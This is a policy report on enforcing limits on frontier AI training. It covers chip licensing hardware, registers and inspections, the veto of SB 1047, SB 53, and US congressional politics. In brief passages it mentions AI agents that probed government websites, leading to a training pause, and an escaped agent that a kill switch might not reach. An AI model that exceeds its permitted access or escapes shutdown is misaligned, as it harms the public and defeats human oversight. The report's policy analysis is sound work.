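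The Act has two larger gaps as a tool for policing training. It covers exported chips, while most frontier developers train in the United States. And the software would show where a chip is but not what it is training, which a regulator enforcing a cap would need to know. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, presents this second limit as a privacy protection.

### Licences enforced by the chip

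*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the check into the chip. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor" that handles everything going in or out. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys that let the chip prove its identity, and could also destroy the chip's circuits.

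One proposed rule would require a chip to hold an unexpired licence to take part in a computation above some size. In a simple version, the regulator would approve a run and sign a digital licence stating which chips may take part, how much compute they may use and when the licence expires. The guarantee processors would check the signature and exchange encrypted messages to add up the compute used across the run. Once the total passed the legal threshold, the chips would continue only while the licence was valid.

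Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the permit example, had a 90-day licence for its 120-day run. Its chips would stop on day 90 unless the regulator renewed the licence. The regulator could end the run by doing nothing, whereas today it would have to detect a violation, prove it and persuade a judge. The chips could also stop working unless updated every three months or so, which would let officials change the threshold on every chip within that time.

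Parts of this system exist. Nvidia's recent chips can encrypt the data they process and prove that their hardware is genuine. But in April 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that Nvidia's encrypted computing did not yet work across several chips, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. The complete system, with its sealed enclosure, guarantee processor and running total across a data centre, is still a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but say that early versions may have to compromise on security.

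A successful attack on the system could be worse than the violations it prevents. Whoever controlled the licences or updates could shut down a country's AI chips, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. A stolen signing key would let its holder authorise any run. The guarantee processor could also read a company's most valuable secrets as they passed through it. Petrie and colleagues would publish the full design for anyone to examine, keep the tamper response separate so that nobody could trigger it remotely, and report only totals to outsiders. These measures may not be enough to earn trust. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in much simpler location software, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). Nvidia denies that the software has any.

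The system would also miss every chip already sold. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5× a year, today's chips will make up about 6 percent of it after three years, but they would still be enough for training runs as large as today's.

### From first signal to court order

Suppose Congress has required permits for training runs above 10^26 operations and created a register of chips. A company called Birch starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 60,000 H100s without applying. The run will take 97 days.

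| Day of the run | Step | Authority needed | Share of run finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | An engineer tells the agency about the run | Legal protection for the engineer | 21% |
| 22 | The agency finds Birch's chips in the register, listed as serving customers | Access to the register | 23% |
| 36 | Birch's electricity company and data-centre landlord hand over records | A subpoena, with 14 days to answer | 37% |
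| 40 | Inspectors copy Birch's training logs and budget | A warrant | 41% |
| 43 | A federal judge orders Birch to stop | A temporary restraining order | 44% |

The inspection is the step most likely to decide the case. By day 43 Birch has used about 9 × 10^25 operations, still below the threshold, so the agency has to prove that Birch planned to exceed it. The engineer's word might not be enough, but a budget for 97 days of training would be.

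In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a crime, for example by showing that the site was due for inspection under a neutral plan. Congress could try to allow AI inspections without a warrant, as it does for gun dealers, but the Court permits this for very few industries. A warrant is a minor obstacle when a judge can decide the same day.

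The restraining order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. The agency then has to win a preliminary injunction at a hearing where Birch can contest the evidence. An agency with emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act could issue its own order first and defend it afterwards, which might save a few days.

This timetable is optimistic. If Birch or its landlord fought the subpoena and delayed the order by two months, it would come on day 103, after the run had finished. The agency would then have to look for copies of the model, which is much harder than stopping a data centre. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the agency automatic access to electricity and rental records for registered sites, without a subpoena.

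### Evidence from other countries

None of these American powers would work at a data centre abroad. BIS agents inspected Megaspeed alongside Singaporean police, and an American warrant would have had no force in Singapore, which is separately investigating the company. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which would give Malaysia something close to a register.

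The United States can press other governments to help. Under the November rule, Commerce threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need American licences for advanced chips, except for chips going to American companies that report on them. This leverage is weak against China, which makes some of its own chips, and it would weaken elsewhere as Chinese chips improved. To verify a mutual limit, the United States and China would each have to accept inspections or trust the same hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several states could jointly control the rules on the chips, but no state has agreed to this.

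Registers, customer checks and inspections need laws and staff but no new technology. Location checks are nearly ready. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that using software to locate a chip by timing its replies is feasible and relatively cheap. A later IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, co-written by Avellar, lists checks that governments could introduce in about a year. A government still has no proven way to confirm how much compute went into a rival's model without seeing records that the rival would want to keep secret.

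## The veto of California's SB 1047

These enforcement powers need the approval of both a legislature and an executive. In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier-model safety bill stricter than any state law adopted since. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The state Senate had first approved the bill in May by 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted it the next day by 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown while the bill got weaker. The legislature did not try to override the veto, which would have taken two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly.

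### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The bill had no revenue test, so a well-funded start-up without sales would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

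Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down, including by stopping the training run. The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. No official had to approve the protocol, but its protections had to meet a duty of "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from weapons, cyberattacks or crimes committed by a poorly supervised model.

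Before using or releasing the finished model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause such harm, keep detailed records of the tests and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it except to train or evaluate it.

SB 1047 would have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from 2026, and to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued for damages, a court order or a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's compute cost, rising to 30 percent for later violations. The first penalty could have reached $100 million for a $1 billion training run, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. But the state could have collected a penalty only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

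### What the amendments removed

The first drafts required something like a self-issued training permit. Under the March version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't, it needed extra safeguards and could not start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The April draft, published as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), made the certification optional but still barred developers from starting training while that risk remained.

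By mid-June the ban had disappeared from the Assembly committee's summary of the bill, and the final text doesn't contain it. The committee stressed that the bill created no licensing regime and no ban above a compute threshold. Its version still required one approval before a developer could use or release a model, a certificate from an accredited private auditor, starting in 2028. In the final bill, the auditor only wrote a yearly report, and the developer could continue even if the report was bad.

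In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the last round of changes. According to Calvin, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, dropped a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division and moved its three most important tasks to an existing agency. He also removed the threat of perjury charges, penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor imminent risk, and explicit references to court-ordered shutdown or deletion of a model. He replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care".

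Some of the August changes made the bill stronger. One required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports. The final text also left the conditions for court orders to ordinary law, whereas the April draft had allowed them only in response to harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic worried that the attorney general could use such orders to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. Calvin answers that California courts grant them only against a threat of irreparable injury.

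### Whether it would have slowed development

The table applies the four tests to the April draft and the final bill.

| Test | April draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reach training and internal use? | Training, through the ban on starting risky runs | Internal use, through the ban on using risky models |
| Does it restrict an input? | No | No |
| Could it lower the rate of progress? | Yes, if planned runs looked too risky to start | Slightly, unless a model stayed too risky to use |
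| Whom does it cover? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million |

The rule on internal use was the part of the final bill most likely to affect the pace of AI progress. It exempted only a model's own training and evaluation, so a developer apparently could not have used a risky model in its research, including to help build the next model. No state has since adopted such a rule.

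The effect would have been small for a model that passed its assessment. Suppose the assessment takes a month, the developer starts its next six-month cycle during that month, and the new model would have made its researchers 20 percent faster. Losing that help for one month lengthens the cycle by about five days, which slows the developer by roughly 3 percent.

The final bill would have caused a larger slowdown only if a developer could not make a model safe enough to use. Even then, the developer could have kept training that model or started another. The developer would also have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgement only in court. A court might have read the duty to avoid "producing" a dangerous model as a reason not to train one at all, but Weil points out that ordinary negligence law rarely goes that far. The bill would probably have required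 more care without slowing development much.

The bill's rules for cloud providers would also have changed little. Providers would have had to identify customers renting enough compute to train a covered model, but only on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. By the figures used earlier, that is about 100,000 H100s, while 29,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. A provider with a mid-sized cluster could therefore have rented out enough compute for such a run without identifying the customer.

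### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 over its effect on innovation, while Elon Musk, the owner of the AI developer xAI, supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The Office of Senator Scott Wiener called it a "light touch" measure that codified promises the largest companies had already made. That was largely true of the protocols, but the bill would have made the promises enforceable.

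Investors also campaigned against the bill. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had registered lobbyists on it, as had OpenAI. A common complaint was that the bill would discourage companies from publishing open-weight models, because nobody can recall or supervise the copies. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The worry still had some basis, because a developer could be liable if someone cheaply modified its published model and used it to cause a catastrophe.

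Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject the bill. Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote in a letter to the Assembly's speaker that the tests and standards the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped. They thought the government could better prevent biological or nuclear attacks by controlling the physical tools needed to make the weapons. They also feared that the bill would entrench large companies, weaken America's lead over China and intrude on a federal matter. But they supported its whistleblower protections and public reporting.

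In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argued that the bill would duplicate federal work, and called it premature. A coalition objected in a letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, that the bill regulated model development instead of misuse.

Academics disagreed as well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it, mainly because she thought it was likely to harm open-source work and academic research.

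More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter of support, even though several of those companies opposed the bill. The signatories cited the risk that models would soon help people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Labour organisations had backed the bill since the spring, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA later joined them. More than 120 actors and other Hollywood figures also asked Newsom to sign. The bill did not address their jobs or the use of their likenesses, and they argued for it on grounds of public safety.

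### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill as written. It objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a developer over an inadequate protocol before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's own safety policy had taken its leaders months to write, and applying it to a product for the first time had revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic therefore doubted that a state agency could tell which precautions worked.

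Anthropic proposed that companies be required to publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, but be free to decide what it contained. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop the new regulator, the perjury clause, and the rules on uniform pricing and customer checks by cloud providers. It wanted companies to have 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours.

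The legislature dropped the regulator, the perjury clause and the pricing rules, but kept the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The Los Angeles Times counted Anthropic among the supporters, which slightly overstates the support in its letter.

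### Polls with different questions

Polls on the bill in 2024 gave conflicting results. In late August the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, found that about 70 percent of Californians supported the bill and 13 percent opposed it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which had fought the bill since the spring, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against.

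The institute's question described a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions. This summarized the duties fairly but mentioned no costs or objections. The Chamber's question described a new state agency deciding how companies could develop AI, small start-ups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats, and companies leaving California. Fines that large were possible only for companies that had spent over $100 million on compute for one model. By late August, the bill no longer created the agency that would have overseen them.

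The 42-point gap in support suggests that many people had no firm opinion and responded to the description they had just read. The polls show that Californians liked the idea of safety tests, but are weak evidence of how voters would have reacted to a real campaign for or against the bill.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law limited to the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

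OpenAI's capable o1-mini, released that same month, was some evidence for this, since it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The $100 million minimum would also have exempted increasingly capable models over time. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.5× a year, matching a $100 million model costs about $22 million a year later and $1 million after three years. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but not the minimum cost.

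The April draft had partly addressed this problem by also covering models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Wiener and his colleagues later removed that clause and added the minimum cost, which reassured start-ups but made the bill more open to Newsom's objection.

Even so, the objection is a better argument for adding rules on small models than for vetoing rules on large ones. The largest models usually gain new abilities first. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, praised Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), but covering small models would have burdened those same groups. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

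He also complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". That objection makes sense for software that screens job applicants, where the danger depends on the use, but less so for a general-purpose model, which can both summarise an email and look for weaknesses in a power grid. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, before any customer had chosen a use.

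Newsom's request for more evidence was a stronger argument. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, and in 2024 nobody had good tests for catastrophic abilities. Anthropic accepted this point too, but concluded that the law should be flexible. The company expected models to have a serious potential for misuse in one to three years. Twenty months after its letter, it announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking.

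Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and disagreed with those who wanted to leave the matter to Congress. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi replied to the veto message line by line and noted that the bill mostly required a developer to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That makes Newsom's description of the standards as stringent less convincing, but Zvi's summary omits the bill's ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

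### Rival explanations of the veto

Many of the bill's supporters blamed the veto on industry pressure. Powerful companies and investors had lobbied against the bill, and Newsom mentioned near the start of his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But the lobbying doesn't prove that industry changed his decision. Newsom also signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, though none threatened frontier developers in the same way.

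Another explanation is Newsom's national ambition. He could not run for governor again, and many people expected him to run for president. A veto pleased Pelosi, several House Democrats and potential donors in Silicon Valley. But signing a popular safety bill could also have helped a presidential candidate, so the veto is poor evidence that ambition motivated him.

Newsom may also simply have disagreed with the bill. Less than two weeks before the veto, he said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. His later support for SB 53 only partly fits this explanation. It shows that he would accept a law for frontier models, but SB 53 kept the size threshold he had criticised and removed the duty of care. The duty of care may therefore have troubled him more than the threshold did. It was also what the industry most disliked, so it is unclear from the public record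 how much the companies influenced his judgement.

### From a duty of care to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened experts to advise on rules for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The website California Compute lists Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, among the experts.

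The group's final report, published in June 2025, took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. It also advised against relying on compute alone to decide which developers a law should cover.

Wiener built SB 53 around disclosure. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it, citing the expert group and the lessons of SB 1047. The law is close to what Anthropic had requested in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. But it leaves out liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. It also neither bans the use of a model that poses an unreasonable risk nor requires an audit, although Illinois brought back the audit requirement in 2026.

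SB 1047 would have given California more power to respond to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours, because the bill counted a serious failure of controls as an incident if it increased the risk of catastrophe. The attorney general could also have argued that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care and sought a penalty of a tenth of the model's compute cost. The bill's ban on risky internal use would probably not have applied, since it exempted reasonable evaluation.

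### The veto as a precedent

The veto does not prove that no strong AI law can pass, though it is sometimes taken that way. One governor made the decision, in the state with the most to lose if AI companies left, nearly two years before the incidents of 2026. A different governor might have signed the same text. The final bill also contained no permit, ceiling or tax, so the veto is only indirect evidence about how politicians would treat those designs.

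Other legislators may learn more from the reactions to the amendments. Anthropic viewed the bill more favorably after its enforcement was weakened, but the R Street coalition acknowledged the changes and still opposed any regulation of model development. Lofgren and Eshoo also opposed the amended bill because they thought the science wasn't ready and the matter belonged to Congress. A law that restricted training directly would face the same objections, and further concessions on penalties or paperwork would not answer them.

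Newsom has since ordered research into a "kill switch", one of the bill's ideas. From January 2025, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled, which might not include an agent that had escaped.

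## Political conditions for adopting a binding law

Congress put drugs and air traffic under strict federal control soon after disasters. But in each case, a sponsor and a federal agency had already been working on the problem for some time, and most of the law came from that work.

### Three disasters and the work that came before them

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the law did not require the company to check that the mixture was safe. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the bottles only because they were mislabeled as an "elixir", which implied that they contained alcohol. It had no power to act against a medicine for being unsafe.

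Senator Royal Copeland had been trying to pass a stronger drug law since 1933, with the FDA's help and despite opposition from manufacturers. After the deaths, Congress added a rule that companies must show the FDA a new drug is safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, about eight months after the poisonings.

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly about high prices, and introduced a bill in 1961. By early July 1962 his colleagues had badly weakened it. Then the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market while it was causing severe birth defects abroad. Both houses unanimously passed a stronger bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October. Its best-known rule required companies to prove that a drug works. Kefauver had wanted this rule all along,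 and it had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative.

Aviation legislation took longer. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress paid for better equipment and set up a temporary board to modernise air traffic control, but civilian and military officials kept managing the same airspace separately. In April and May 1958, military jets hit two more airliners, and about 60 people died. The day after the May collision, Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a single aviation agency, drawing on a plan President Eisenhower's advisers had already recommended. Eisenhower signed it that August, 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision and three months after the May collision.

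In all three cases, Congress acted when it did mostly because of the disaster, but most of the law's content came from earlier work. None of the three presidents blocked the law. Because a law passed in every case, these examples don't show how often a disaster fails to produce one. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, polls found that around 90 percent of Americans supported background checks for gun buyers. A bipartisan bill to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Democrats held 55 seats at the time, one fewer than they will hold in January 2027.

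### Sponsors without an agency

AI legislation will have plenty of sponsors in the next Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, will join the House in January. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus will help write bills and respond to incidents.

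Kefauver and Monroney each had one main bill, whereas Congress now has at least half a dozen for frontier AI, which have different triggers and put different officials in charge. The committees are also competing. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan split the bipartisan package they drafted in June into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, Saxena reports. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against a select committee on AI, which would take work away from their own committees.

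The United States also lacks an agency with the experience the FDA had in 1937. The federal testing centre, CAISI, evaluates models by agreement with developers. The June draft would have written CAISI into law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, but its stated task is to coordinate the government so that America keeps its lead.

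As for the disaster, the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody. Thalidomide suggests that a law could still pass, since most of the drug's victims were abroad and Americans were reacting largely to a near miss. But Americans had seen photographs of children the drug had harmed, and the victims of a break-in at a software company are harder to picture.

### Public demand

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In a Gallup poll, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (cited in Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In an Annenberg survey, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans (cited in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

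*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in an NBC exit poll for the 3 November election, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a major factor. Crowell & Moring say the same answers were about AI and data centres together. If that is right, the combined 56 percent includes both people who fear superintelligence and people who fear higher electricity bills. Two-thirds of voters in the poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a data centre near them but still voted for Republican candidates.

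That last finding is a reason not to read too much into the election, since voters can dislike AI without basing their vote on it. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, as The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes.

None of these polls asked about a licence or a ceiling. Gallup came closest, because its question mentioned slower development as a downside, but respondents who supported "rules" may have had only audits in mind. As with SB 1047, the answers might also change with the wording. Public demand is probably strong enough for some federal law, but too vague for Congress to know which one the public wants.

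### The developers' consent

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

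In the 1920s, aircraft makers and airlines asked Congress to regulate them because crashes were frightening away passengers. This is only a partial precedent for AI, because the aviation rules helped airlines sell tickets, whereas a rule on pace would limit what AI developers could sell. AI developers have a different reason to want a binding law. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so even a chief executive who wants a slower pace may be unwilling to slow down until a law makes every company do so.

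The developers' behaviour fits this explanation. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites, the Associated Press reported. Within eight weeks OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google had two new models, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Anthropic finished a training run in September or October, according to METR. It was also due to sell shares to the public on 19 November, and a listed company may find it harder to explain to shareholders why it is holding back when its competitors aren't. A sceptic could also say that the developers want credit for caution without giving anything up. Both explanations imply that voluntary pauses will be short.

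Calling for slower AI progress does not imply support for a particular law. Neither Anthropic's draft bill nor OpenAI's plan includes a permit requirement for training or a cap on compute.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended without signing. Each of the six companies promised internal controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all.

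The companies are supposed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and they want the oversight committee to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, and it would not slow progress even if everyone kept to it, because nothing in it would make a developer wait before starting its next model.

The four-point AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders could still affect whether Congress passes a binding law. Opponents of legislation can now point to it as an alternative. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson had argued two weeks earlier that the companies "can self-police". But the accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White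 House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A senator could copy the four promises into a bill and ask any signatories who objected to explain why. Such a bill could lead to compulsory audits, but not to slower frontier AI progress. If a signatory misses its January deadline, supporters of legislation will be able to cite that as a simple example of an unenforceable promise.

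### Campaign money

Two networks of political committees, both funded in large part by the AI industry, fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Both totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

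According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still open. Public First spent $63 million and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Those success rates are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and no record on AI.

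Two individual races are better evidence. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in June. Bores lost, although Public First had spent $15 million to help him. In November, Leading the Future spent over $4 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, and she lost a seat that Republicans should have held easily. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks gave little direct support to candidates in general elections. Money may matter most in primaries, where few people vote and most know little about the candidates. A legislator who saw Bores lose might still hesitate to sponsor a strong bill, even if the money didn't cause his defeat.

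### Counting the votes

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats from January. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

| Route | Senate votes | House votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill that Trump signs | 51 | 218 | None |
| Ordinary bill that Trump signs | 60 | 218 | 4 senators |
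| Any bill over Trump's veto | 67 | 290 | 11 senators and 31 representatives |

The 60-vote rule exists because senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate. A majority could abolish it, but Chuck Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected as their Senate leader on 1 December, hasn't committed either way (Mesa 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). For the next two years, Trump's consent matters much more than the filibuster. A bill that he vetoed would still need 67 senators even if the rule were abolished, and a bill that he was willing to sign could probably win the four Republican votes it would need under the rule.

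He has given little sign of consenting. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Shortly before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, though NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes him adding that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell* argues that Democrats are unlikely to win even four Republican votes for almost any bill, because whoever casts the 60th vote would face a well-funded primary challenger. Its examples are health subsidies and the minimum wage, on which the parties have long been opposed, whereas AI divides Republicans. Josh Hawley has been pressing for a vote on his testing bill, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget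 bill. Winning four Republican votes for a modest law therefore looks possible, but there is no comparable evidence that eleven would support one.

Budget reconciliation needs no Republican votes, but the Senate's rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is only incidental. Congress could use reconciliation to tax compute, though a licence or a cap would almost certainly not qualify.

Supporters could also attach a measure to a bill the government needs, just as congressional leaders are adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. When Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him, its only override of his first term. But leaders usually reserve this route for measures that both parties accept, because a divisive one could stop the whole bill from passing.

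### Federal law and the states

Industry's main goal in Congress has been preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, which is a fair argument against having fifty sets of rules for everyday software. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because the three relevant state laws closely resemble one another.

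The administration has tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and put some broadband funding at risk for states with "onerous" ones. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a federal scheme preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC disputes the legal authority for both the order and the statement. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, so a legal threat can weaken a state law without a judgment. The Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force has since taken over the work of challenging state laws, according to Bracewell's *The Implications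 Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Trahan's rewrite would make the FRONTIER Act a federal floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. The change makes the bill easier for Democrats to support and harder for industry and Republicans. CCIA and its members would be subject to a federal law as well as most of the state ones.

In the 1960s, carmakers accepted federal emissions standards largely to avoid different ones in each state. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards but let California keep stricter ones. A similar bargain on AI might preserve the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois and block new state laws.

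A federal floor would also require someone to decide which state laws are "more protective". Suppose the federal law required a report within 72 hours and an audit every year, and a state required a report within 24 hours and an audit every two years. The state law would be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits. Congress could avoid much of the litigation over such cases by requiring courts to compare the laws one duty at a time.

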